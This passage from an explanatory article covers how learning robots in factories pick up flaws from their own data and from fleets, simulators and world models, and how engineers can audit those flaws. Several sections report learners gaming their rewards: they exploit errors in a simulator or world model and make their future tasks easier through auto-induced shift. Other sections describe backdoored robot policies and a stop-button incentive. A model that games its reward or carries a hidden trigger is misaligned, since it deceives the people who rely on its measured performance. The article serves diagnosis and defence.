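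A longer log would still give the wrong slope. Measuring the tightness of each socket would not help either, because this controller always gives the same socket the same force, so the log has no data on what a different force would have done. A robot that only imitated the controller would avoid this error, since it would copy the forces without estimating their effect. The error affects systems that use the log to predict what each force will do and then choose their own forces.

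The result is exact only if the controller reacts within the same press and nothing else changes the force. If the controller adjusted only the next press, and each socket's tightness were unrelated to that of the one before, the regression would give the correct value of 2. But sockets from the same batch tend to be alike, which would bring back some of the bias.

Process engineers have known about this problem for half a century. Box and MacGregor (1974), in *The Analysis of Closed-Loop Dynamic-Stochastic Systems*, warned that standard methods could produce incorrect models from data collected under feedback control. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering the true process when no outside signal disturbs the loop. Neural networks have not removed the problem.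 *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) points out that the direct approach fails to recover even a linear process from infinite data if the disturbance model is wrong.

### Adding a test signal

The remedy is to vary the force on purpose. George Box wrote in 1966 that to learn what happens when you interfere with a system, "you have to interfere with it (not just passively observe it)" (quoted in MacTutor's *Quotations George Box*).

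In the connector cell, a computer could add a small random force *r* to each press, chosen without regard to the socket:

u = −K · y + r.

If *r* is 1 newton, the controller cancels half of it, so the force rises by 0.5 newtons and the connector goes 1 hundredth deeper. Dividing the added depth by the added force gives 2, the true effect. In general, *g* equals the covariance of *y* and *r* divided by the covariance of *u* and *r*. The tightness of the sockets does not affect either covariance because it is unrelated to *r*. Statisticians call a signal used this way an instrument.

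The analysis has to make use of *r*. If an engineer adds the random force but then runs the ordinary regression of *y* on *u*, the slope will be

(g · V_r − K · V_d) / (V_r + K² · V_d),

where V_r and V_d are the variances of the test force and the disturbance. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10*, gives a more general version, although one slide has a minus sign in the denominator where his earlier equations imply a plus. With no test force, the formula reduces to −1/K. With V_r a quarter of V_d, the slope is 0, which would suggest that force has no effect. Even with equal variances it is only 1.2.

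Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, found the same pattern in a simulated system of two variables that influence each other. The true effect of one on the other was +1, but regression on ordinary operating data gave −0.125. Adding a test signal raised the regression estimate only to +0.035, while using the signal as an instrumental variable gave 0.990. They also report a smaller error in a model of a power converter, where estimates from ordinary operation were off by 30% to 60% on weak grids.

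The test need not be disruptive. If the five kinds of socket in the table are equally common and the computer adds or removes 1 newton at random, a thousand presses give an estimate of *g* with a standard error of about 0.36, which is easily small enough to establish that the true effect is positive.

When a process responds with a delay, changing the controller's settings during the recording can also work. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, shows why with a process in which each reading depends on the previous reading and the previous control action:

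y(t) = −a · y(t−1) + b · u(t−1) + noise.

If the controller always sets u = −f · y, the data determine only the sum a + b · f. When f is 0.5, a process with a = −0.5 and b = 2 produces the same data as one with a = 1.5 and b = −2, even though the control action has opposite effects on them. If the engineer changes f to 0.3, the sums become 0.1 and 0.9, so the two processes produce different data.

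A very good controller creates a different problem. If it holds every connector at exactly the right depth, the recorded depth never changes, so it contains no information about the sockets. Desai and colleagues recommend looking at the controller's effort instead. Here that would be the force, which is still higher for tighter sockets.

Reinforcement learning has an advantage here because a robot that practises usually adds some randomness to its own movements. This randomness serves the same purpose as the test force, provided the training method accounts for it. A log from an old scripted controller has no such variation. The advantage fades as a policy settles into making the same movement every time.

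### Faults that nobody inspects

A robot can also affect which results enter the database. Suppose the connector arm flags any of its boards that it classifies as badly assembled, and an inspector examines only those. In this *selective labels* problem, the system's own decisions determine which cases get a correct answer.

Suppose that, out of 10,000 boards, 300 have a tilted connector and 200 have a crack on the underside. The arm detects tilts much more reliably than cracks, so it flags 270 of the tilted boards but only 10 of the cracked ones, along with 70 good boards.

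| | Faulty | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and inspected | 280 | 70 | 350 |
| Not flagged | 220 | 9,430 | 9,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The factory has only the data in the first row. From that data, it would estimate that 80% of the arm's flags are right and that cracks make up about 4% of faults. Cracks actually make up 40% of faults, and the arm has missed 44% of all faulty boards.

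Retraining can make this worse. If the software counts every unflagged board as good, 190 of the 200 cracked boards enter the training set as examples of good work. If it leaves out the unflagged boards, it has only 10 cracked boards to learn from. Suppose the team then decides that 70 false alarms are too many and sets the arm to flag fewer boards. It now flags 200 boards, of which 190 are faulty. The recorded accuracy of its flags rises from 80% to 95%, but it misses 310 faulty boards instead of 220.

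Inspecting a random sample of the unflagged boards would reveal the problem. In a sample of 500, the inspector would expect to find about 11 faulty boards, which implies roughly 220 among all the unflagged boards, give or take about 125. Each sampled board stands for 19.3 unflagged boards, so it should have a weight of 19.3 in training. Without the weights, the training set would still contain too many flagged boards and too few of the faults the arm misses.

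### Loops within and between machines

In the inspection example, the arm's flags determine its next training set, which changes its later flags. Engineers call this a direct feedback loop because the system's output affects its own training data. Such a loop is fairly easy to find, since the same team usually has both the policy and the log.

In a hidden feedback loop, two systems affect each other through the physical world. Suppose the connector arm learns from an inspection camera's pass or fail results, and the camera's software also learns. The software treats the average connector position over the last seven days as normal and passes any board within 0.1 millimetres of it. Pressing slightly further to the left is faster, so each week's training moves the arm 0.05 millimetres to the left. The camera passes those boards, and the seven-day average moves left with them. After ten weeks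 the connectors are half a millimetre out of place and every board has passed. A fixed standard would have stopped the drift at 0.1 millimetres.

Neither system's log shows an error. The arm has a perfect pass rate, and the camera's software has accurately learned what recent boards look like. If the two machines come from different suppliers, perhaps nobody examines both logs together.

Random variation can also expose such a loop. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013) proposes adding a little random noise to a system's predictions and checking whether its later predictions are related to that noise. Because the noise is independent of everything else, any relationship must come from a feedback loop. In the simplest case, later predictions change by β times the noise, so regressing them on the noise estimates β, the strength of the loop. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015)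 also presents the method.

In the factory, an engineer could shift the arm's target by a different random amount each day, up to 0.02 millimetres, and record the camera's standard for normal the following day. A standard based on a seven-day average should move by about a seventh of each day's shift, while a fixed standard shouldn't move. For this test, the engineer has to suspect that the arm and camera may be connected, but doesn't need to know how.

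### Rewards for making the work easier

So far, the robot has changed its data by accident, but training can also reward it for doing so. Krueger and colleagues use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes. Such a shift can be good, as when an effective collision warning makes collisions rarer in the data. It becomes a problem when a system gets a better score by making its future inputs easier.

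The connector arm could do this by handling tight sockets so badly that operators start sending those boards elsewhere. Its success rate would rise even though it had not got any better at pressing connectors. Whether the arm would learn this depends on whether training gives the earlier bad presses any credit for later successes on the easier boards.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by 0.5 but adds 1 to the next round's. The learner was meant to maximise only the current round's reward (its discount factor γ was 0), so it should always have defected, and ordinary learners almost always did.

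The researchers then added an outer training loop that ran many learners side by side, each in its own copy of the game, and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that had been cooperating was more likely to be copied, because its earlier choices had raised its current reward. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, even though the rules for reward had not changed and each learner still trained only on the current round. Comparing the learners more often also made cooperation more likely. A second test, in which the learner could make a prediction task easier by giving a deliberately bad answer, produced similar results.

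An outer loop was not always necessary. Q-learning, one of the methods from the warehouse example, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, again with γ at 0. The learner tended to repeat its previous action, so it mostly observed a reward of 0 for cooperating after cooperating and −0.5 for defecting after defecting. Defecting would have earned 0.5 more in either situation, but the learner came to estimate the two actions as about equally good. Much as with the pressing-force log, the learner was misled because it compared actions taken in different circumstances.

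In a simulated news recommender, the outer loop made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The outer loop caused more change than ordinary training only once the recommender was more than about 60% accurate. A system can therefore pass a test for this problem while it is weak and fail it after becoming more capable.

Factories can create an outer loop without thinking of it as training. A team might try ten versions of a policy on ten arms and keep the one with the best output at the end of the week. If one version gets the best output by causing difficult boards to go elsewhere, the team will end up selecting for that behaviour.

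Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that the benefits of one learner's earlier actions go to another. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its ordinary level, although in one setting learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the recommender. A factory could apply the method by rotating the ten policies among the ten arms every shift. But the method assumes that the copies do not affect one another, which is not true of cells that share a conveyor or a stock of parts. All these experiments used small artificial environments, and there seems to be no published case of a factory robot exploiting its influence in this way.

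### Robots retrained on their own attempts

Despite these risks, several recent robots have improved by practising on their own data. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes FIND, a system that lets a laboratory arm practise without anyone tidying up after each attempt. The arm had eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging up a mug and taking it down. Each attempt started from the scene left by the previous one, so the robot's actions shaped its training data by design.

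In each round, a general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Terra, first identifies which tasks are possible in the current scene. Software then picks one at random, favouring tasks with low recent success rates. After the attempt, GPT-5.6 Terra compares pictures from before and after and gives a reward of 1 or 0. As with the plug-inserting arm, a small network learns to correct a frozen model, here a vision-language-action model.

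Over five training runs, the average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%, as judged by people in separate tests with 20 attempts per task. The model's assessments during training put the final rate at 70.4%, which is close enough to suggest that reward errors did not inflate the result much. In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, people had to intervene 30 times, usually because the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position.

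FIND does not appear to discard failed attempts. It trains on a mix of the robot's own experience and 400 human demonstrations. Its two other safeguards are the choice of tasks and a gate that applies a correction only if the critic predicts it will beat the frozen model's movement by a set margin. Removing either of these two substantially reduced the improvement. A task could still have got worse without this showing in the published average, since Fang and colleagues plot individual task results from only one run.

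Both safeguards also make the log less representative. A task's weight is 1 minus its recent success rate, with a small minimum. If two tasks are always possible and the robot succeeds at them 90% and 40% of the time, their weights are 0.1 and 0.6. The robot would then practise the harder task six times as often. Its logged success rate would be 47%, although its average across the two tasks is 65%, so an engineer who judged the robot by its raw log would underestimate it.

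The gate creates a selective-label problem. When the critic wrongly rejects a good correction, the robot never tries it in that situation, so the log contains no direct evidence of the mistake. The 30 rescues have a similar effect. Fang and colleagues explain that the training data covered many of these scenes poorly, and because a person cleared them up, the robot got little practice recovering from them.

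A related system called PARTS concentrates practice on the steps that keep failing. According to Le Fil Robotique's machine-written summary, *De la préformation à la maîtrise* (2026), people identify these steps and reset the scene, while automatically generated checks give a reward for each step. The original policy stays frozen for everything else. Again in the laboratory, success rose from 32% to 61% on two-armed tasks and from 50% to 95% on one-armed tasks, after an average of a few tens of minutes of practice per task.

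Amin and colleagues' box-folding robots and Wang and colleagues' shelf-stocking robots also learned from failures as well as successes. A simpler approach is to train the policy to imitate only the successful attempts. Leaving out the failures removes bad movements, but it can narrow what the robot is able to do.

Suppose the connector arm grips half its connectors from the left, with 80% success, and half from the right, with 60%. After one round of filtering, 57% of the remaining examples use the left grip. If each new policy reproduces those proportions and collects the next round of data, the left grip's share reaches 95% after ten rounds. The success rate has risen from 70% to 79%, but the arm has almost stopped using the right grip, which it will need if a new board has a tall component on the left.

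Mixing in old demonstrations, as FIND does, counteracts the narrowing but limits the arm's success rate. If half of every training set came from demonstrations that used both grips equally, the left grip's share would level off at about 57%, and the success rate would stay at about 71%.

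## Behaviour inherited from other robots, pretraining and simulators

A factory can inspect its own cameras, test station and database, but much of a new robot's behaviour may come from other sources. Data from other robots, images from the internet, videos of people working elsewhere and practice in simulation can all shape the robot's policy before it presses its first connector. The people who run the line may never have seen any of these data.

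### Robots that pool their experience

In October 2016 the Japanese robot maker FANUC (2016) announced a plan with the chip company NVIDIA for factory robots that learn together. Eight robots would learn in an hour what had taken one robot eight hours. MIT Technology Review's *Japanese Robotics Giant Gives Its Arms Some Brains* described how training would feed into a central computer, which would send trained models back to the robots. Yezhou Yang, a robotics researcher at Arizona State University, warned in the article that operators would treat the result as "a black box". Google had already tried pooling robots' experience in the laboratory. According to Google Research's *Deep Learning for Robots*, 14 robots practised grasping household objects, and each day's attempts trained the network that they all used the next day.

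FANUC's arithmetic depends on an hour of training on one robot being as useful as an hour on any other. A much larger test came in October 2026, when researchers from Tsinghua University, Infinigence AI and AgiBot presented Collective Experience Learning. Le Fil Robotique's *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* (2026) lists these affiliations. The researchers' paper, *Learning from Fleet Experience*, covers five tabletop tasks at a single collection site. The most industrial was packing a phone and its accessories into a box.

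The team first trained a vision-language-action model on human demonstrations and corrections. After that, people only reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Successful attempts from all the robots went into a shared store, and the policy learned by imitating them. It never imitated failures, but the failures determined which successes it was trained on most.

When an attempt fails, software takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end. It compares this clip with every stored success, using features of the camera images and the positions of the joints, and picks the ten successes with the closest matching stretch. It then adds a second of recording on each side of the match and raises the priority of everything in that stretch:

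new priority = 0.88 × old priority + overlap.

Each priority belongs to a one-second series of movements, and the overlap is the fraction of that series inside the matched stretch. Training draws each series with a probability proportional to its priority, which starts at 0.5. A series' priority rises towards 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8.3, if every failure matches it, and halves roughly every five or six failures if none does.

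The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data. The table gives the success rates for the smallest and largest fleets they tried on each task.

| Task | Starting policy | Smallest fleet | Largest fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | 96.7% (4 robots) | 99.2% (16 robots) |
| Folding clothes | 85.8% | 83.3% (4 robots) | 98.3% (16 robots) |
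| Charging a phone | 60.0% | 40.0% (2 robots) | 97.5% (16 robots) |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | 75.0% (8 robots) | 93.3% (32 robots) |
| Packing a phone | 79.2% | 50.8% (4 robots) | 98.3% (96 robots) |

On every task, the largest fleets produced policies that beat the average of six people operating the robots by remote control. The smallest fleet always ended up with a worse policy than it started with, though the difference was within the margin of error for flowers and clothes. Each robot practised for the same time regardless of fleet size, so the small fleets also had less data. The results therefore cannot separate the benefit of more robots from the benefit of more recordings.

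The choice of training recordings strongly affected the success rate. With 16 robots packing phones, the rate was 86.7% when failures guided the choice, but 64.2% when training drew evenly from the store of recordings. The lower rate was 15 points below that of the starting policy, even though every recording in the store showed a success.

### How one cell's habit could reach the others

The worn fixture from an earlier example, which makes an arm nudge every board to the left, could affect a whole fleet. Suppose one of twenty connector cells has this fixture. The nudge helps there, so it appears in that cell's successful recordings. When an arm in another cell fails in a similar-looking scene, the software may retrieve a stretch of those recordings that includes the nudge. Repeated failures of the same kind would raise that stretch's priority further, and all twenty arms would practise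 it.

If the nudge made presses fail in the other cells, the method would partly correct itself, because failed attempts never enter the store and the other cells would still supply successes without the nudge. A nudge that only scuffed the boards or wasted half a second would be harder to remove, because those attempts would still count as successes.

The idea that one robot's habit could spread to the rest is inferred from how the method works. *Learning from Fleet Experience* does not report a case of this, and a score of success or failure would not reveal a habit that did no obvious harm. The closest measurement comes from the earlier training stage, in which people corrected the robots. When the corrections came from one robot, success on the two test robots fell from 63.3% to 1.7% at stool assembly and from 15.8% to 0.8% at phone charging. When four robots supplied corrections, the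 rates were 80.0% and 59.2%. The paper suggests that the policy may have adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's behaviour. However, single-robot training improved performance on the flower and clothes tasks, so it does not always do damage.

AgiBot reported that the success rate and output of fleets using SOP, another of its shared-learning systems, dropped at first when it moved them to unfamiliar sites. A few hours of training at the new site brought both back up.

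Pooling can also mix up data from different sources. During the 96-robot run, 30 faults affected 22 robots in about seven hours of operation. After a fault, a new control program may take over the robot while the central computer is still computing a movement for the old one. If the late reply were recorded in the new program's log, it would be paired with an unrelated camera image. The policy would learn from this false pair, and no error message would appear. The team's software prevents this by tagging every message with the identity of the program that sent it and discarding any that do not match.

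### Internet data and videos of people at work

Developers usually build a vision-language-action model by taking a model trained on pictures and text from the internet and training it further on robot demonstrations. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that the internet data exposes the model to bias, misinformation and harmful content. This exposure does not show how much of that content affects the way a robot moves.

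Videos of people doing manual work are a more direct influence, and developers have a strong incentive to use them. In *ZEGO* (2026), a robot model called Dyna-2 scored an average of 20% on 14 physical tasks after training on 1,000 hours of human video, and 53% after training on 1 million hours. The later robot training was the same in both cases.

A video of a person contains no robot commands, so software has to learn from something else in it. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) sorts the methods into four groups. Some turn the video into robot-style demonstrations, some extract explicit information about the actions and the task, some use the video only to train the part of the model that processes images, and some learn to predict actions and how scenes change. The system in *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) trained partly on about 7,800 hours of first-person video.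 Software had estimated the position of each hand and converted it into movements for a robot hand. This approach can train a robot to imitate a worker's awkward grip or skipped check.

Some of the largest collections come from factories. Build AI's *Egocentric-10K* contains 10,000 hours of head-camera video from 2,138 workers, and the company calls it the first collected exclusively in real factories. Its successor, *Egocentric-100K*, has 100,405 hours from 14,228 workers in 85 factories. Each clip comes with a factory number, a worker number, its length and some technical details of the file, but not what the task was, whether the worker did it correctly or whether the method was safe.

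It would often be impossible to add that information by watching the clips. The pictures in the larger set are only 456 pixels wide. A sample calibration file gives a focal length of about 138 pixels, so one pixel near the centre covers about 3.6 millimetres at a distance of half a metre. At that distance, a connector sitting a millimetre too high would not look out of place.

The people being filmed may not know what the cameras record either. According to The Wire's *Told to Train AI Models, Indian Workers Fought Back*, workers at a garment factory on the outskirts of Delhi opened their cameras, played the memory cards on their phones and found three-minute clips that had recorded their voices as well as their hands and their work. Build AI's two collections have no sound, but a manufacturer that buys a finished policy can't easily find out which kind of recording it was trained on.

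Developers filter their data. *Ego Guidance* (2026) kept only 66% of DROID, a shared collection of robot recordings, after removing failures, attempts with no motion and those without valid instructions or action labels. These filters remove useless recordings, but they would keep one in which the robot succeeded in a clumsy or risky way. *RoboAlign* (2026) adds that a general-purpose model trained on unsafe movements could bias the robot policies built on it, and that it is hard to find out after deployment what data such a model learned from.

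### Safe lessons and unsafe skills

A robot can acquire a dangerous ability from harmless training data. *HazardArena* (2026) describes a test with a real robot and five families of tasks, each with two safe instructions and a closely matched unsafe one. In the family involving a baby, for example, all three instructions were to hand something over, and one was unacceptable only because of its meaning.

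After training on safe tasks alone, the robot completed 46.0% of its attempts at safe tasks and 39.6% of its attempts at unsafe ones, so it was about 86% as successful at the unsafe tasks. A second version, which the team trained with added examples of refusal, completed only 0.4% of the unsafe tasks, while its success rate on safe tasks was about the same as before, at 47.4%.

The hazardous skill came from the safe demonstrations, which taught the robot how to hand things over but gave it no reason to stop. The experiment does not show that internet pretraining contributed anything harmful. Completion rates can make a robot look safer than it is. On long tasks, the robot sometimes began the dangerous procedure and failed only because it lost its grip or made too many small errors, so a more skilful robot might have finished it.

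Policies can also learn irrelevant behaviour from shared data, as three did when they reached for a Coke can instead of a spoon.

### Practice in a simulator

In simulation, a robot can practise millions of times without breaking a board. But the simulator's physics is approximate, and if an error makes the task easier, training will favour movements that exploit it. Dharna and colleagues devote a category of their collection to learners that broke the intended limits of their training environment.

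*AlphaNIST* (Zhang, Akinola and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated arm on all 20 tasks of a standard assembly board, including electrical connectors, pegs, gears and nuts. The policy received a single reward when a part came within a millimetre of its final position, minus small penalties for large, fast or forceful movements. Its success rate in training was 98.2%. A connector almost a millimetre short of its final position would count as a success but might make a loose contact.

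The training ran 64,000 copies of the scene at once. The published settings imply about 65 years of simulated practice, or roughly 140 million attempts if each lasted 15 seconds. A physics error that occurs once in a million attempts would then appear about 140 times, giving training many chances to reinforce behaviour that exploits it.

Zhang and colleagues ended any attempt in which a joint exceeded the real arm's speed or torque limits. This stops the policy from relying on movements the arm could not make, but it does not correct errors in how the simulator models contact, such as the friction between a nut and a thread.

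Several of the policy's methods depend on contact, such as tapping a small nut repeatedly on one side to turn it and pushing a connector against the board to reorient it. These may be real skills that nobody thought to teach, or some of them may work only with the simulator's friction model. The team acknowledges that its limits on speed and torque do not show that the policy can tolerate errors in the contact model, and plans to test it on a physical board.

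### Practice in a learned world

Some robots practise in a *world model*, a neural network trained on recordings to predict what will happen after each movement, often as video. Engineers do not have to program the physics, but the predictions can be wrong in ways that nobody programmed. Ha and Schmidhuber described an early case in *World Models* (2018). Their agent trained inside a learned version of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs. It found ways to move that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting at all, but these did not work in the real game. Making the model's predictions more random made such errors harder to exploit.

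The same thing has happened with robots. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid had to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. The policy learned to move the hand into a lifting pose because the world model then wrongly predicted that the box would jump into its grasp. The team ran this policy on the real robot and retrained the world model on recordings of what happened, which corrected the error.

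*PlayWorld* (2026) reports that in several comparison runs, policies seemed to improve inside a world model while their success rate on the real robot fell. The paper recommends checking progress on the real robot and stopping early, or keeping the policy close to its pretrained version.

A world model can pass an ordinary accuracy test and still have this weakness. Suppose that 98% of the recorded presses in the connector cell are straight and 2% are steeply angled. Straight presses succeed 80% of the time, as the model predicts. Angled presses never succeed, but the model lets the connector pass through the rim of the socket and predicts 90% success. Over all the recordings, the model predicts a success rate of 80.2% when the true rate is 78.4%, an error that an engineer would probably accept. Training then moves the policy towards angled presses, and the real success rate drops to zero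 while the predicted rate rises to 90%.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition that fits this example: a world model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that would perform better in the real environment. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. The proof shows that a wrongly ranked pair exists, not that every training run will find one. The paper also derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead the robot may plan, within which a weaker guarantee against exploitation holds.

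The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that in assembly work, slight errors in geometry or force can change the outcome of an insertion. It recommends checking whether a world model ranks several versions of a policy in the same order as the real robot does, and searching for movements that exploit the model's errors. The method in *HaWMPO* (2026) lowers the influence of predicted movements that look badly wrong. This helps only if software can recognise the error, and a prediction in which a connector slides smoothly through a plastic rim might look normal.

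### Data that somebody has tampered with

The errors described so far were accidental, but someone could also corrupt a robot's learning on purpose. Afroze, Tu and Hei (2024), in *Securing the Future*, list three things an attacker might alter during learning: the training set, the sensor readings or the robot's surroundings. The attacker therefore needs access to at least one of these, but not necessarily to the factory. Access to a supplier's dataset or a shared store of robot experience could be enough, and an altered pretrained model could spread the behaviour to every cell that uses it.

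Some attacks simply make the robot perform worse. Afroze and colleagues cite an experiment in which bursts of random observations reduced a robot's learning performance. An ordinary test is likely to catch this because the success rate falls.

A *backdoor* is harder to find because the policy works normally until a particular cue appears, and then it does what the attacker wanted. It is in effect a shortcut that somebody added deliberately. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) cites two studies of backdoors in vision-language-action models. One, *DropVLA*, targets individual actions, and the other uses physical objects as the cue.

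Performance tests can miss a backdoor because they measure the robot on ordinary work. If the cue never appears among a thousand test boards, a compromised policy can score as well as a clean one. Even if the cue appeared by chance on one board in 10,000, a thousand-board test would have about a 90% chance of missing it. If it did appear once, the robot would make one bad press, which an engineer could easily blame on a faulty connector.

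## How to find out what a robot has learned from

A policy can score well on ordinary boards whether it uses the seating gap, uses the tray colour or contains a backdoor. To find out which policy is running the connector arm, an engineer has to audit the training data as well as the arm's behaviour. The engineer could first list every route by which data reach training, then the origin of each record. The next step would be to change one input at a time, compare what the arm does, and trace any suspect behaviour back to the recordings that produced it.

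### Routes and records

Working backwards from the training program is a more reliable way to list a robot's data sources than walking round the cell, which mostly turns up sensors. An engineer can check which files the program reads, which programs write those files, and which rules drop or reweight records on the way. This might turn up a script that discards every attempt longer than 20 seconds, which would not appear on a list of sensors. Each entry should also state how the data are used, for example as an input to the policy or as part of its score. If a reward model supplies the score, the audit should also cover the check on its scores before training.

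*Data lineage* is the history of a single record, from the device that produced it to the training runs that used it. Suppose a robot arm presses a connector in crookedly and the board fails its test. A technician straightens the connector, and the board passes a retest. If the production database keeps only the latest result for each serial number, training will reward the crooked press. Every machine has worked correctly and the stored result is true, so the problem can be found only by tracing the record's history.

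The lineage of each attempt should include the version of the policy that moved the arm, any intervention, every test result with its time and source, any later edits, and the training runs that used the attempt. It should also cover attempts that the software discarded, at least by recording how many there were and why they were discarded. Kube and colleagues conclude that progress towards industrial use depends on building robot models into "auditable deployment stacks".

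### Drawing the cell as a graph

A full inventory may contain dozens of routes, too many to test at once. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to work out which could matter. The method uses a *causal influence diagram*, which has a node for the system's decision, at least one for its reward, and others for any other variables of interest. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. An arrow into the decision node means the system observes the variable at the other end before it decides.

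For the connector arm's choice of whether to press a second time, the diagram might contain these arrows:

- socket type → seating gap → gap reading → decision
- socket type → tray colour → decision
- seating gap → final fit
- decision → final fit → test result (the reward)

A variable has a *response incentive* if, under every optimal policy, changing the variable would change the decision in at least some cases. To test for this, the engineer first deletes the arrow to the decision from any observation that cannot add information about the reward once the other observations and the decision are known. A variable can then have a response incentive only if a path still leads along the arrows from it to the decision.

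The first step requires only the graph and a rule called d-separation. Two variables are separated if every path between them is blocked. A known variable blocks a path that runs through it, unless two arrows on the path point into it. In that case, the path is blocked unless the variable, or something it affects, is known.

Tray colour is connected to the test result through the socket type, the gap and the final fit. The arm's gap reading contains errors, so knowing it does not block this path. The arrow from tray colour therefore stays in the diagram, and the arm may have an incentive to respond to the colour. If the arm could observe the gap without error, the gap would block the path and the colour would add no useful information. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which colour was useful because the gap was hard to measure.

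An *instrumental control incentive* is an incentive to influence a variable as a means of getting reward. It is possible only if a path leads from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. No path leads from the decision to the tray colour, so the arm has no incentive to influence which trays arrive. But if the software scores the operator's use of the stop button as a failure, the diagram gains a path from the decision to a loud crack, then to a stop, and then to the reward. Setting the software to ignore stops would remove the arrow from the stop to the reward, but a stop that halts the press still affects the final fit, so another path remains.

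Everitt and colleagues proved that both tests are correct for a given diagram, but the diagram may be wrong. In an earlier example, an inspection camera accepted connectors whose position was close to the average of the past seven days. An engineer who did not know this would draw the camera's standard as fixed, and the test would show no incentive to influence it. In the real cell, the pressing position affects the seven-day average, which sets the standard and so affects the next week's results. To show this, the engineer would need a separate set of nodes for each week, because these diagrams cannot contain loops.

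Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires the causal relationships to be known in advance and cannot compare the strength of different incentives. The method also describes optimal policies, whereas a real policy may use a cue that an optimal one would ignore. The diagram is therefore a good way to choose what to test, but it can't rule out that the robot uses a particular cue.

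### Swapping the trays

In an *intervention test*, an engineer deliberately changes one thing and keeps the task the same. To test for the tray-colour rule, the engineer could take 100 boards with tight sockets and 100 with loose ones, and put a random half of each kind in blue trays and the rest in grey. The engineer should freeze the policy during the test so that the arm does not learn from it. The results might look like this:

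| Socket | Second presses in blue trays | Second presses in grey trays |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Loose | 45 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

The rate of second presses changes by 86 to 88 percentage points when the tray changes, but by only 8 to 10 when the socket changes. Because the engineer assigned the trays at random, the difference must come from the trays. Their colour may not be the cause, since the blue trays might also be shinier or have a different rim. The engineer could find out by painting some grey trays blue.

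A cheaper version uses stored camera pictures. Software recolours the tray in each picture, and the engineer compares the movements the policy proposes for the original and the edited copy. This gives a matched pair for every board without using up any connectors. However, the editing may leave marks that affect the policy, and the comparison does not show how the rest of the attempt would have gone.

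Conclusions are harder to draw when nothing changes. If none of 50 matched pairs shows a difference, the true rate of differences could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 pairs, this upper limit falls to about 1%, but the result still applies only to the test conditions. The arm might use tray colour only when glare hides the gap, and a test in good light would miss this.

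Changing one cue at a time can also miss a shortcut when two cues carry the same information. If blue trays have square corners and grey ones have round corners, a policy may behave as before when only the colour changes, because the corners still identify the tray. The engineer would have to change both together. Testing every combination of five two-valued cues takes 32 set-ups, which is one reason to draw the diagram first. The tests also depend on somebody suspecting the right cue. Xing and colleagues, who demonstrated the camera-viewpoint shortcut, acknowledge that their analysis cannot identify the specific shortcuts policies learn from very large datasets.

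### An effect is not always the intended effect

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots follow their instructions. They kept the scene fixed and changed only the name of the object to pick up, always choosing another object that was visible and within reach. Of the four policies they tested, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 are vision-language-action models, while FastWAM and LingBot-VA also learn to predict how the scene will change. The table shows which object the robots clearly tried to reach.

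| Policy and setting | Object now named | Object named originally |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The robots mostly went for the object that usually appeared with the scene. In simulation, every object they could pick up had appeared in training, so unfamiliar objects do not explain the result.

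A cruder test could have suggested that the robots chose objects by following the instruction. When the researchers replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence on the same group of simulated tasks, success fell from 98–100% to between 49% and 87%. The instruction clearly affected the robots' behaviour, but it rarely determined which object they picked up. Examining the networks could have been just as misleading. Simple classifiers could identify the newly named object almost perfectly from the internal signals of π0.5 and GR00T, but this information did not control the movement.

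If changing an input changes the robot's behaviour, that input has some effect under the test conditions. To find out whether the effect is the intended one, the engineer needs a case in which the intended rule and the shortcut call for different actions. Testing the connector arm with a tight socket in a grey tray would show which rule it uses, whereas covering its camera would show only that it needs a picture.

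### Moving the camera and hiding the joint readings

Moving the camera can also make a policy that hasn't learned a shortcut misjudge positions. The connector arm should then miss by roughly the distance the picture has shifted. A shortcut would be more likely to send the arm accurately to a different socket, one that was paired with the new camera angle in training.

Public benchmarks can suggest where to look. The test set that Fei and colleagues introduced has 10,030 altered scenes. According to *DIVA* (2026), its camera changes cover position, angle and field of view. In October 2025, Fei and colleagues reported that the original OpenVLA model succeeded in only 15.6% of the altered scenes. A year later, the model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 87.8%, but in only 60.9% when the camera moved.

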